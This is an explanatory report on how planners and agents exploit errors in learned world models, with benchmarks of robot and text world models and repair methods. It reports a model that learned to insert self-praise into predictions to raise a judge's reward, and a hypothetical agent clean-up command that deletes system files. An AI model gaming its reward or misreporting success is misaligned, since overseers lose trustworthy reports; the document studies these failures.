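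The team then tested whether the same model could at least tell good plans from bad ones. At 300 saved states, the model ranked eight candidate plans from each of three sources, and the team executed all of them.

| Source of the eight plans | Correlation of predicted and real error | How often the model picked the best plan (chance: 12.5%) | Real error of the plan it picked | Average overestimate |
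|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions from the training recordings | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Proposals from a network trained on the recordings | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 | 1.2 |
| Plans from long gradient search | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 | 17.4 |

The model had some skill at ranking ordinary plans but none at ranking plans that a search had already optimized against it. It was best at ranking the recorded actions, but these led to the worst results because they were not chosen for the current goal. The proposals did better because they were directed at the goal and stayed close to movements in the data.

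One recent experiment suggests that the method of search may matter less elsewhere. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners on simulated navigation tasks. All of them overestimated their return by about 2 points, and the researchers found no evidence that their combination of gradient search and sampling exploited the model more than sampling alone. Part of the overestimate came from a value estimate that the researchers had deliberately fitted toward the high end. The gap grew with longer plans, from 2.05–2.19 points at 10 steps to 2.41–2.56 at 30. The result is evidence against the idea that gradient search always exploits a model the most, but it gives no reason to trust any of the planners' predictions.

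### A bound on the error

A standard result, the simulation lemma, gives an upper bound on the error in a predicted score when the world model is nearly right at every step. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and *R*max, that the agent already knows the reward for each situation and action, and that a reward *t* steps ahead counts γ*ᵗ* as much as one now, where γ is the discount factor. The total score can then be at most *R*max/(1 − γ).

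Let *p* be the real distribution over next states and *p̂* the model's. The total variation distance between them is the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place. Suppose it is never more than ε, in any situation and for any action. For a fixed policy, write *V* for the real expected score from a given state and *V̂* for the predicted one. The derivation takes four steps:

1. A score is the immediate reward plus γ times the average score of the next state. The immediate rewards are the same in reality and in the model, so they cancel when one score is subtracted from the other: *V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ p(s′)[V(s′) − V̂(s′)] + γ Σ [p(s′) − p̂(s′)] V̂(s′)*.
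2. The last term is the cost of misplacing probability now. At worst, a share ε moves between a state worth nothing and a state worth *R*max/(1 − γ). This changes the score by at most γε*R*max/(1 − γ).
3. The other term is the error carried over from later steps. If Δ is the largest error in any state, this term is at most γΔ.
4. Therefore Δ ≤ γε*R*max/(1 − γ) + γΔ. Moving γΔ to the left and dividing by 1 − γ gives the bound:

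*Δ ≤ γ ε R*max */ (1 − γ)²*

With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and *R*max = 1, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01/0.0001 = 99, and the highest possible score is 100. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing about a long task, even though the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability at each step. With γ = 0.9, the same model has a bound of 0.9 out of a possible 10. The bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead still matter. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases this horizon from 10 to 100.

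*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the bound of 99 is higher than the error can actually get, because its derivation overcounts. The derivation counts another 1% of the probability as misplaced at every step, which eventually adds up to more than 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the real and predicted distributions still overlap. After *t* steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε)*ᵗ*, the same calculation that gave 37% for 100 steps. This lowers the bound for the example from 99 to 49.7, and no smaller bound can hold in general.

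A case with two states reaches that limit. Suppose a robot arm earns 1 point for every step it holds a cup. The model predicts that the arm will never drop the cup, but at each step the cup really has a 1% chance of slipping and staying on the floor. The model predicts a score of 100, and the real score is about 50. An error of one percentage point per step makes the real score half the predicted one because the model misses the same irreversible event at every step.

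When an agent chooses between policies, the possible loss doubles, because the model may underrate the best policy and overrate the one the agent picks. Lobel and Parr's figure then becomes 99.5 out of 100. The formula is also hard to apply in practice, because ε has to hold for every situation and action, including those absent from the data. A developer can measure the average error on recordings, but putting that average into the formula gives no guarantee.

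*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines how a model ranks policies rather than how large its errors are. Under its definition, exploitation requires a pair of policies where the model ranks the worse one higher. The paper proves that such a pair exists for practically any imperfect model when an agent can vary its policy continuously. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies does not eliminate such pairs. The proof covers tasks with finitely many states and actions, and it does not show that the ranking error is large or that any learning algorithm would find it.

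The paper therefore also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan before a large reversal becomes possible. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the total variation error is 0.01, and the developer will tolerate reversals of up to 1 point, the effective horizon is 11 steps. Up to that horizon, a policy that beats another by more than a point in the model can't lose to it by more than a point in reality. A one-point reversal may still be large, because the agent can earn at most 11 points.

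### Short rollouts in response

If errors grow with the length of a rollout, an obvious response is to keep rollouts short. The difficulty is that tasks are long. Janner and colleagues separated the two lengths in a method called model-based policy optimization, or MBPO. It repeats the following cycle:

1. The current policy acts in the real environment, and the program stores what happens.
2. Several neural networks learn to predict the next state and reward from all the stored data. In most of the experiments there were seven.
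3. The program picks stored states at random and runs the current policy for *k* steps from each one inside the model, using a randomly chosen network at each step.
4. A standard learning algorithm for direct-acting agents improves the policy on these predicted steps.

Every rollout starts from a situation that really occurred. Any point in a robot's thousand-step run can be a starting point, so the agent can practise the last few steps without the model having to predict the first 900. To make up for the rollouts being short, the method generates many of them, 400 for each real step in most experiments.

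The choice of *k* trades off two parts of the team's bound on the error. One part is proportional to *k* times the model's error, so it grows with each predicted step. The other reflects the difference between the new policy and the older ones that collected the starting states, and it shrinks as γ to the power *k* + 1. The first version of the bound assumed the worst about how much the model's error grows when the policy changes. Under that assumption, the best value of *k* was 0, meaning that an agent should not use the model at all. When the team used the slower growth in error that they had measured, a short rollout was best.

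On the one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and at 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning. On a four-legged robot, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading direct-acting method did after 3 million. All of these robots were simulated.

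Janner and colleagues also looked for model exploitation and did not find it. For the one-legged robot, predicted and real scores rose and fell closely together. On the other tasks, the model tended to underestimate the robots' scores. This is the best evidence that exploitation is avoidable in practice, although it concerns average scores on tasks where a fall has minor consequences. It is consistent with the proof that reversals always exist, because a policy that practises close to real data may never encounter one.

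Practical systems usually mix real steps with predicted ones. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), there are often 5 to 20 predicted steps for each real one once the model has proved reliable. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts the length of each rollout to an estimate of where the model is accurate. Jiang and colleagues start some rollouts near decisive moments, such as the instant before a grasp. Planners that work at decision time can replan after every few movements, so that a new camera image replaces the accumulated predictions. Others penalize plans for which the model's predictions are uncertain.

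Short rollouts can end before a problem appears. If the arm would touch the hand 20 steps from now and the rollout ends after 15, the program can anticipate the contact only through its estimate of later reward, which in MBPO is also learned from the model's predictions. Shortening rollouts also doesn't help when the model gets the first step wrong.

### Better predictions can lead to worse decisions

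Agents may still exploit a world model's mistakes as the model becomes more accurate. Developers usually train a world model to predict well on average over its data, but the agent needs it to be right about the few situations that determine which action it should choose. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named and measured this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*.

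A model that is more accurate on average can be less safe to plan with. In an invented example, one model of the robot arm's surroundings is off by 10 millimetres in every frame. Another is off by 1 millimetre in 999 frames out of 1,000, but in the remaining frame, where a person reaches across the counter, it places the person's hand 200 millimetres from its true position. The second model's average error is about 1.2 millimetres, so it would score far better on any ordinary accuracy test. The first would be much safer to plan with, provided the arm stays a few centimetres away from people.

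Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot. For each model, they compared the accuracy of its predictions with the reward that a planner earned with it. The planner tended to earn more with more accurate models when the test data came from expert runs, but there was no clear relationship when the data covered the full range of possible situations. Training a single model for longer could also lower the planner's reward while the model's predictions were still improving.

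The researchers then searched for changes to one cart-and-pole model that would lower the planner's reward without making the model's predictions less accurate. They altered only the last layer, which holds about 1% of the parameters. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while accuracy on the test data rose slightly. Ordinary training doesn't search for such changes, so the result doesn't show how often they arise, but it does show that a model can score well on accuracy and still have a fault serious enough to ruin the task.

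The mismatch can also be harmless. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, point out that an agent may act in ways that never expose an inaccurate model's errors, or may seek out the few states where an accurate model is wrong. So whether a model is good enough depends on how the agent uses it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*, conclude that a learned simulator may be useful for ranking policies and still be unsafe for optimizing them. Likewise, in the maze experiment, the model could rank ordinary plans but not plans optimized against it.

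Some researchers have tried to train models directly for making decisions. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to data near the best path through the task. In their cart task, the agent then learned from fewer examples, but the method requires someone to know the best path beforehand, and models trained too narrowly around that path performed badly on small deviations from it.

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, treat training as a contest instead. One side looks for the policy whose predicted and real scores differ most, and the other corrects the model errors that this policy reveals. The model then doesn't have to predict details that don't affect the score, such as static on a television in the background, so more of its capacity can go towards reducing errors that an agent could exploit. In simulated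 control tasks, this reduced prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained only in the resulting simulator performed nearly as well as possible in the true environment. The corrections need real outcomes from the situations where the model is most wrong, so using this method on a physical robot would require a safe way to collect them.

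## What happens when a physical robot acts on a wrong prediction?

Usually the robot just fails at its task. It closes its gripper on air, or drops what it was carrying. A wrong prediction causes harm only if it changes what the robot does, the robot moves before anything corrects the error, and the movement reaches something it can damage. Tests published in 2026 show that many robot world models predict success for actions that fail. Researchers know much less about how often such predictions lead to injury or damage.

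### From a lost hand to contact

The safety survey by Wang and colleagues follows errors through six stages, from the sensors to the data that a robot stores for later training. It gives the hypothetical example of a robot that loses track of an obstacle it can't see. The same thing could happen to the arm that lifts a cup beside a person's hand:

1. **Observation.** The arm reaches across the counter and blocks the camera's view of the hand.
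2. **State.** The world model's internal estimate of the scene should keep the hand where the camera last saw it. After a few frames without a view of the hand, the estimate loses it.
3. **Prediction.** Every rollout starts from this estimate, so every rollout shows the cup moving over an empty counter.
4. **Planning.** The straight route now carries no predicted penalty and reaches the shelf sooner than the route up and over. The planner ranks it first.
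5. **Control.** The motors carry out the movement, and the gripper hits the hand.
6. **Feedback.** The arm finishes the task and the log records a cup on the shelf. If no sensor registered the contact, the developers may add this run to the training data as a success.

Many prediction errors don't affect what the robot does. Wang and colleagues call an error decision-critical if it changes a decision that matters for safety, such as which plan ranks as the safest. If the model predicts that the person's hand is three centimetres too far to the left, the planner may still choose the route up and over, and the error does no harm. The same error matters if the arm's planned path passes two centimetres from the person's fingers.

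Investigators could therefore look for the cause of an accident by putting the hand back into the estimated scene and running the planner again. If the planner now picks the longer route, the missing hand explains the original choice. If it still picks the straight route, the fault lies elsewhere, perhaps in too small a penalty for contact. The survey warns against blaming the world model for every collision, because an accurate prediction can still lead to a bad plan or a badly executed one.

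### Delay, force and irreversibility

A new camera image can correct a wrong prediction if it arrives in time. Suppose a person's hand comes back into view when the gripper is 20 centimetres away and moving towards it at half a metre per second. If the arm takes a tenth of a second to react, it travels 5 centimetres before it starts to brake. Braking at 2 metres per second squared takes another 6 centimetres, so the gripper stops about 9 centimetres short. If the arm takes half a second to react, it hits the hand at full speed, because it would travel 25 centimetres before starting to brake.

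Planning adds to the delay. *DexWAC* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured this delay for a program that controls robot hands and issues its commands in blocks of 16. On the same type of graphics card, generating one block took 0.12 seconds, while generating 32 candidate blocks and choosing the best took 3.1 seconds. Comparing more candidates may produce a better plan, but the scene may change in the meantime so that the plan no longer fits.

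The damage also depends on how hard the arm hits and whether it keeps pushing. An arm's kinetic energy increases with the square of its speed, so an arm that moves twice as fast hits with four times the energy. After contact, a simple position controller acts like a spring and pushes harder the further the arm is from its commanded position. If the world model predicted empty space, that position may lie 5 centimetres beyond the hand. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, the arm then presses with 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag, until something stops it.

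A firm grip and a weak one can look almost identical in a predicted video. Liu and colleagues point out that small differences in position, timing or contact force can turn a successful grasp into a slip or a collision while barely changing the predicted images. *WorldArena 2.0*, a benchmark for robot world models, has therefore added touch prediction to its tests to bring them closer to what real robots deal with.

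A robot can correct some mistakes but not others. If its gripper misses a cup and the cup stays upright, the robot can look again and retry, but if it spills hot coffee on someone, no later action can undo the burn. Wang and colleagues use the term recoverability for whether a system has a feasible way back to an acceptable state and enough time to take it. A prediction error of one centimetre can therefore be trivial when the robot places a cup in the middle of a counter but serious near the edge, where the cup could fall.

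### World models that predict success for failing actions

In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 configurations of world models for optimism bias, the tendency to predict success for actions that fail. They took action sequences that complete a task and altered them so that they should fail, using a weak grip, an early release, a slip while carrying, a shaky contact, a tilted wrist or a reach that overshoots. They kept the starting image the same. Vision-language models then judged whether the predicted video showed the failure. On a sample labelled by experts, these models agreed with the experts more than 85% of the time.

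The failure-preservation score is 100 minus the percentage of failing action sequences for which the model predicts success. Across the 12 configurations, it ranged from 12.8 to 87.2. The six that take motor commands as input, as a robot's planner would supply them, scored below 50:

| World model | Ordinary tasks completed in the prediction | Failure preservation |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion parameters | 14% | 48.7 |
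| The same, after further training on successful robot runs | 92% | 23.1 |
| DreamDojo, 14 billion parameters | 18% | 12.8 |
| The same, after further training on successful robot runs | 92% | 12.8 |
| Cosmos-GR1, 2 billion parameters | 68% | 17.5 |
| Cosmos-GR1, 14 billion parameters | 54% | 15.4 |

Further training on successful runs made the smaller DreamDojo far better at showing ordinary tasks and worse at showing failures. A developer who tested it only on ordinary tasks would see a large improvement and miss the decline. Larger models weren't better at preserving failures either.

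The score may reflect two different faults. Yang and colleagues describe a biased prediction as one that still matches the successful original after the actions have changed. A model could produce such a prediction because it tends to predict success or because it barely responds to its commands. The larger DreamDojo completed only 18% of ordinary tasks, yet it still scored 12.8, which suggests that the second fault contributes to the score. Both faults are dangerous when a planner relies on the model to distinguish good actions from bad ones.

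Models that take written instructions scored higher than those that take motor commands, with scores ranging from 30.8 to 87.2. This comparison is hard to interpret because a written instruction can state that the gripper lets go too early, which motor commands only imply. Wan 2.1, a general video generator, had the top score. In a pilot study, its videos were often too poor to show a recognizable success, so its high score is weak evidence that it predicts failures well.

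A likely cause of the bias is that robot recordings contain mostly successful demonstrations. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, give a short proof of why such data can leave a model insensitive to actions. Suppose that the recordings show only one action, *a* = π(*x*), for each situation *x*. Let *f*(*x*, *a*) be any model that predicts whether an attempt will succeed. Now define another model that looks only at the situation:

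*h(x) = f(x, π(x))*

*h* and *f* give the same answer on every recorded attempt, so they have the same training error. If operators always gripped the cup firmly, a model could fit the recordings perfectly without learning that a weak grip drops it. The proof shows that fitting the recordings more closely won't necessarily fix the problem. It doesn't show that real networks end up like *h*, because they may learn about weak grips from similar situations. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* proposes that plausible but wrong predictions concentrate where the training data are thin.

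### Predicting the arm but not the object

MiraBench evaluates predicted videos without real recordings of the altered actions. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions with real recordings of the same commands. The recordings show two kinds of robot, as well as human hands, picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and opening drawers. Most episodes lasted about two minutes and contained many attempts, of which about 40% failed. Each world model received the first camera image and the full list of recorded actions, and had to predict the rest of the episode. In one example, the real gripper misses a piece of fruit that the predicted gripper picks up.

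The best model, GE-Sim 2.0, predicted the robot's own movements very well. Over full episodes on one robot, it scored 97.0 out of 100 for placing the arms correctly across three camera views. It scored 73.5 when the test covered the positions of the arms and objects in the main view, and 60.3 for physical outcomes, such as whether the gripper was holding the cup at the end of an attempt. A model can evidently predict an arm's position almost perfectly and still be wrong about what the arm has picked up. The scores use different scales, though, so the gaps between them aren't exact measures of accuracy.

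A robot arm's movement follows closely from its commands. Whether it lifts a cup also depends on friction, grip and differences of a few millimetres in position, which are much harder to see. Most of the models did worst at picking up fruit, the task with the smallest objects. Smooth and accurate arm motion in a predicted video of the cup-lifting arm would therefore be poor evidence that the video is right about the cup or a hand beside it.

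Longer predictions were worse for every model. GE-Sim 2.0's combined score fell from 73.9 over the first 30 seconds to 63.3 over the full episode, and Cosmos 3's fell from 54.0 to 26.6. Errors accumulated as described in the previous section, but here they were measured against real robots. The test is harder than normal planning, because a planner gets a new camera image every few movements. It is closer to training or testing a policy on long rollouts.

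### Repairing a model with deliberate failures

Xu and colleagues also tried to repair optimistic models. Their method, CureWM, supplies the missing comparison between different actions in the same situation:

1. Take a successful demonstration, such as an arm picking up a cup and putting it down elsewhere.
2. Keep its actions up to a chosen moment, then alter the rest, for example by loosening the grip. Make several versions, from mild to severe.
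3. Carry out each version in a simulator or on the real robot, and record whether it succeeds.
4. Train the existing world model further on both the failures and the altered attempts that still succeeded, along with its original data.

The third step matters because some altered attempts still succeed. When the researchers labelled every altered attempt as a failure, the model also gave low scores to actions that succeed.

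The researchers tested the method on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The model gives each attempt a value between 0 and 1, and the researchers called a prediction optimistic if it gave a failed attempt a value above 0.5. On 484 failed sequences that they had kept out of the repair data, the share of optimistic predictions fell from 80% to a mean of 38% across four separately repaired models, with a range of 30% to 43%.

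The next table compares one of these repaired models with a version that had the same amount of further training but no deliberate failures. The last column gives the chance that the model assigns a higher value to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure; guessing would give 50%. The repair data came only from the Goal tasks.

| LIBERO tasks | Failures predicted to succeed | Successes predicted to fail | Success valued above failure |
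|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 80% → 30% | 31% → 38% | 50% → 74% |
| Spatial | 64% → 48% | 36% → 35% | 52% → 63% |
| Object | 54% → 37% | 57% → 59% | 47% → 59% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 99% → 99% | 48% → 49% |

On the Goal tasks, the repaired model distinguished successes from failures much better, but it also raised more false alarms. If a robot arm stops for every false alarm, people may switch the warning off. On LIBERO-10, the model wrongly predicted success for only 2.5% of failures because it predicted failure for almost everything. A low rate of this error is therefore not enough to show that a model predicts well.

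The kind of failure in the training data also mattered. In a separate comparison, Xu and colleagues trained one model on 140 altered demonstrations that had failed and another on 140 failures from a policy's ordinary attempts. On held-out tests, the first model scored successes an average of 0.124 higher than failures, compared with 0.014 for the second. This fits the idea that a model learns more from seeing two actions in the same situation, although the two sets of failures also differed in type and timing.

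The team then repeated the repair on a physical arm that moves a cup. They counted a prediction as optimistic if the predicted image was closer to a recorded success than to a recorded failure. Optimistic predictions fell from 27 of 30 failing sequences to 10 of 30. Three people outside the team also judged predictions from the first half of this test without knowing which model had made them. By majority vote, they saw a success in 8 of 15 videos from an unrepaired model and in none of the 15 from a repaired one. The image measure had counted 13 and 6 for the same videos, so it overstated optimism, but both methods showed less optimism after the repair. The samples are small, and the repair did not clearly carry over from moving cups to picking up cubes.

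Better predictions did not make the robots better at their tasks. Average success on LIBERO was 96.8% without the deliberate failures and 96.6% with them. In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, one repaired model opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28 before the repair. Better failure predictions could still help stop a bad action, but Xu and colleagues do not show that they lead to safer behaviour.

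Repairing the model is also limited in practice because someone has to carry out the failing actions to learn what they do. For a robot arm moving into a person's hand, developers would need a dummy hand or a simulator, and the repaired model would be only as good as that substitute.

### Training a policy in a flawed model

A policy that practises in an optimistic world model can earn reward for grasps that would miss in reality. Jiang and colleagues show an example in which the model predicts a successful grasp while the real gripper comes up empty. Robotics researchers call such plausible but wrong predictions hallucinations. Jiang and colleagues' system, WoVR, limits them in three ways:

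- The video model always keeps the first real image in view, which stops the scene from drifting during long rollouts. In training, it also sees slightly corrupted frames, so that it copes better with its own imperfect output.
- Some rollouts start near a decisive moment, as the previous section described, so that they can be short.
- After a first round of practice, the improved policy makes 1,000 more real attempts, and the researchers retrain the world model on them.

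The WoVR paper compares WoVR with WMPO, an earlier method that trains policies in a video world model without such controls. Both methods started from the same vision-language-action model. On LIBERO, each was allowed 2,500 attempts per set of tasks. The table gives average success rates.

| Test | Before practice | WMPO | WoVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, starting from one demonstration per task | 40.5% | 50.9% | 69.5% |
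| LIBERO, starting from all demonstrations | 88.1% | 92.4% | 96.0% |
| Franka arm, three real tasks | 51.1% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| Piper arm, three real tasks | 15.5% | 18.9% | 28.9% |

With the same budget of attempts, learning directly in the LIBERO environment raised the first figure only to 44.6%. So even a flawed world model can help a policy learn more from limited experience, and some of the improvement carries over to real robots. But WoVR used a larger video model than WMPO, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its advantage came from controlling hallucination. The policy also still failed in about 71% of attempts on the Piper arm after practice.

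More practice in the same world model can stop helping. DexWAC used only 50 real attempts per task to adapt its world model, too few to cover every way a robot hand can touch an object. In simulated tests, practice in the world model raised the average success rate from 65.5% to 67.8%. Leaving the policy unchanged and picking the best of its proposals raised it to 66.6%. Liu and colleagues report that further optimization doesn't necessarily bring more gains and suggest that it increasingly exploits errors in predictions and rewards. They say the problem is worst when the program picks the best of many proposals, which fits the selection effect explained in the previous section.

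This is their explanation, and they didn't measure it directly. In another set of simulated tasks, choosing the best of four proposals raised the success rate from 88.1% to 90.2%. When they tried an earlier training method with its original settings, the policy collapsed, which they attribute to errors that built up over the rollouts. Their physical robots used the policy from before it had practiced in the world model, so these results don't show what exploitation does on real hardware.

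Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, try to make exploitation less rewarding. They train a separate network to estimate how unreliable each short stretch of predicted video is. Its training labels come from comparing predictions with recordings of what actually happened, using measures of appearance, depth, motion and image quality. While the policy practises, the program reduces the reward for unreliable stretches:

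*R̂ = (1 − αH) R*

Here *R* is the original reward, *H* is the estimated unreliability from 0 to 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If a predicted grasp earns a reward of 1 but *H* is 0.8, the policy receives 0.76 with α = 0.3 and 0.2 with α = 1.

On three sets of LIBERO tasks, average success rose from 48.7% to 63.7%. A version of WoVR without the second round of real attempts reached 60.9%. The best penalty strength differed between task sets, and the researchers chose it separately for each, which may have inflated the result. On a physical G1 robot, the policy succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, compared with 27 before practice and 29 with WoVR. The improvement is encouraging, but a difference of three to five successes in 40 attempts could easily be chance.

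The formula suits a reward that is never negative, such as a score for completing the task, but it would be dangerous for a penalty because it shrinks the penalty when the prediction is unreliable. With *H* = 0.8 and α = 1, the formula would reduce a 10-point penalty for touching the hand to 2 points. A safety version would have to leave penalties unchanged or increase them when the prediction is uncertain. The unreliability score also depends on how closely whole stretches of video match reality, so a missing hand might hardly affect it because the hand is so small.

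### Task failure and physical harm

Nearly all these results concern whether a robot completes a task or whether a model predicts that it will, and neither is a measure of harm. The success rate falls when an arm misses a cup, even if nobody is hurt, but not when the arm knocks a person's hand and still puts the cup on the shelf. A higher success rate could therefore come with more harmful contacts, for instance if the policy has learned to move faster.

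The physical tests took place under controlled conditions, mostly at tabletops, with 20 to 30 attempts per task. They weren't designed to measure injuries, and their main results don't include contact forces or near misses. They show that prediction errors affect real robots, but not how often those errors would cause a robot in a home or factory to hurt someone.

Wang and colleagues' survey, which draws on 163 works, separates evidence about predictions, plans, actions and long-term operation. MiraBench and WorldOracle provide evidence about predictions. CureWM adds some evidence about task performance, and WoVR, DexWAC and HaWMPO mostly measure whether policies succeed. The survey notes that few studies follow an error from a prediction to its consequence.

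To find out whether the world model caused the cup-lifting arm to bruise someone's hand, a study would need to record the camera images, the estimated scene, the rollouts for both the chosen and the rejected routes, the motor commands and the force of any contact. Researchers could then add the missing hand to the estimated scene and check whether the arm would have moved differently. Without these records, they would know that the system failed but not whether the world model was the cause.

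## What can go wrong when software agents rely on predicted results of their commands?

A software agent can delete the wrong files, overload a machine or corrupt shared records if a world model wrongly predicts that its command will be harmless. Although computers follow commands exactly, the result often depends on details of the machine that aren't in the command, so the model has to guess them. The evidence for these failures comes from tests rather than accidents. In *False Prophets*, a security study from November 2026, Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues wrote that they knew of no publicly available agent system that relied on a world model.

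### Predicting what the computer will return

A text world model is a language model that writes what a computer system would return after a command:

*ô = f(c, h, a)*

Here *c* is a description of the system, *h* is the history of commands and results, *a* is the new command or click, and *ô* is the predicted output, such as a list of files, the structure of a web page or an error message. Adding each prediction to the history produces a rollout.

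A command can change things that its visible output doesn't show. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deleting the file report.txt. The terminal may print nothing, but an attempt to read the file many turns later should return an error. A model that works only from the visible text may respond as if the file still exists. The paper's system, Trace2Env, therefore keeps a separate record of the current state. For each command, a language model proposes an output and any lasting changes, and a checking program tests the changes against rules before saving them. The rules come from logs of past use, so Trace2Env can imitate a system that nobody can copy. In two text games, the actions that agents chose in this simulation remained valid in the real game more often than with ordinary prompting.

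An agent can use a text world model to plan each action before taking it. In the web agent from *RLVR-World* (2025), one model proposes actions and another scores their predicted outcomes against the goal. A simpler agent writes one command, reads the predicted result, and runs the command if the result looks right.

Even correct predictions don't help an agent that ignores or misreads them. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine vision-language models the option of simulating their actions in games, navigation and robot tasks. Although the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, most of the models did worse on average with access to it. The GPT-5 models did not. Across these tasks and a set of visual puzzles, some models used the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases, and agents misused about 15% of the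 predictions. Newer models may do better, and none of the tasks involved a terminal.

### Qwen-AgentWorld and Code World Model

In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained two text world models on more than 10 million recorded interactions. The recordings cover terminals, software engineering, web search, calls to other programs, Android phones, browsers and desktop computers. The models first learned to predict outputs, then to reason before predicting. The final stage of training used rewards based mainly on a language model's judgments of their predictions.

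During that last stage, a model learned to insert praise for itself, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its score without making its predictions more accurate. The team responded by basing a tenth of the reward on automatic checks and tightening the judge's instructions. A model with this habit would be dangerous to use as a safety check, because it would report success whatever the command did.

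The team tested the finished models on 2,170 recorded steps, with a judge comparing each prediction to the real output. The larger model scored 58.7 out of 100, up from 54.7 before its world-model training. GPT-5.4, the best general-purpose model in the comparison, scored 58.3. For details that existed before the recording began, such as installed software versions, the judge checked only whether the prediction was plausible. That is reasonable for a training simulator, but it makes the score a poor guide to whether the model can check a command for a particular machine.

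The main reported benefit is in training other agents. The agents in the next table practised inside Qwen-AgentWorld and were then tested in real environments. In controlled practice, the simulator received written instructions that described the system's hidden state and made it return errors or incomplete results.

| Test | Before practice | After ordinary practice | After controlled practice |
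|---|---|---|---|
| Tool Decathlon (tasks across 32 applications) | 32.4 | 31.5 | 36.1 |
| MCPMark (tasks with many tool calls) | 21.5 | 24.6 | 33.8 |
| WideSearch (collecting facts from the web) | 34.0 | – | 50.3 |

Ordinary practice gave little or no benefit, which Zuo and colleagues attribute to the simulator having too little information to respond faithfully. On WideSearch, controlled practice beat practice with a live search engine, which reached 45.6. The simulated search results deliberately left out details, so the agent learned to open full pages more often, while the agent with the live engine learned to open fewer. The higher score therefore doesn't show that the simulated results were more accurate. Agents evidently pick up habits from a simulator, so one that makes careless clean-ups look harmless could teach them to clean up carelessly.

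An agent can also learn false facts from a simulated search engine, which generates plausible but made-up results that the agent may later treat as true. The team avoided this by setting the search practice in openly fictional worlds, such as one in which 430 people have moved to Mars.

Training a model to predict outputs also made it a better agent, raising its success rate on a set of terminal tasks from 33% to 40%. When it explicitly predicted in its reasoning what the computer would do, it was right 78% of the time, up from 70% before the training, but that still left more than one in five predictions wrong.

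Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025, *CWM*) trained its Code World Model, released in September 2025, partly on records of Python programs running line by line, with the value of each local variable after every line. The training data also included 3 million attempts by software agents to fix code in containers, which are isolated environments that hold a program and everything it needs to run. In tests on smaller models, adding the line-by-line records raised accuracy at predicting a function's output from 45% to 74%, but left the share of real software bugs fixed at about 18%. Adding the agents' attempts raised that share to 22%.

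The full model reproduced more than 96% of the intermediate steps in short Python functions, but its line-by-line records left out global variables and effects outside the program, such as deleted files, which are often what matters for safety. The model fixed 54% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark, with one attempt at each, and 66% when it generated several solutions and chose among them by running tests. Those tests were actually run in a container, so the improvement is not evidence that predicted results can replace real ones.

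### A clean-up that deletes system files

Imgrund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical accident. Before deploying a program, an agent plans to remove files left over from an earlier build. Its clean-up command finds the project through an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to programs. GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests code automatically, sets a variable called GITHUB_WORKSPACE to the project's location.

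The world model predicts what the command would do on GitHub's machines, where it would empty a folder called bin inside the project. The agent sees a harmless result and runs the command on its own machine, where the variable for the project's path isn't set. The shell, the program that interprets commands, replaces the variable with nothing, so the path to the project's bin folder becomes /bin, where Linux keeps basic system programs. If the agent has administrator rights, the command deletes these programs, possibly including the tools for repairing the damage.

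The model's prediction would have been right on a different computer. More recordings from GitHub's machines wouldn't correct it, but printing the variable on the agent's own machine would reveal the problem at once. The agent has to think to check, though, and that is less likely when one language model both writes the command and predicts its result, because the same false assumption can affect both. Wang and colleagues call this a common-mode failure.

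The models also tend to predict success. Imgrund and colleagues ran 700 deliberately difficult scripts and compared the real results with predictions from Code World Model and the smaller Qwen-AgentWorld. Qwen-AgentWorld correctly predicted the exit code, the number that reports success or failure, for 97% of the scripts that finished normally but only 31% of those that ended in an error. Code World Model's figures were 88% and 8%. Only 13 scripts ended in an error, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the direction matches the robot models' optimism bias. The researchers also showed that an attacker could cause wrong predictions in up to 95% of cases in some categories.

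### Which limits better training can remove

No training can produce a model that always predicts correctly whether a program will finish. If such a model existed, someone could write a program that gives the model its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction, looping forever if the prediction is "finishes" and stopping if it is "runs forever". Either prediction would be wrong. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that this problem, called the halting problem, is unsolvable.

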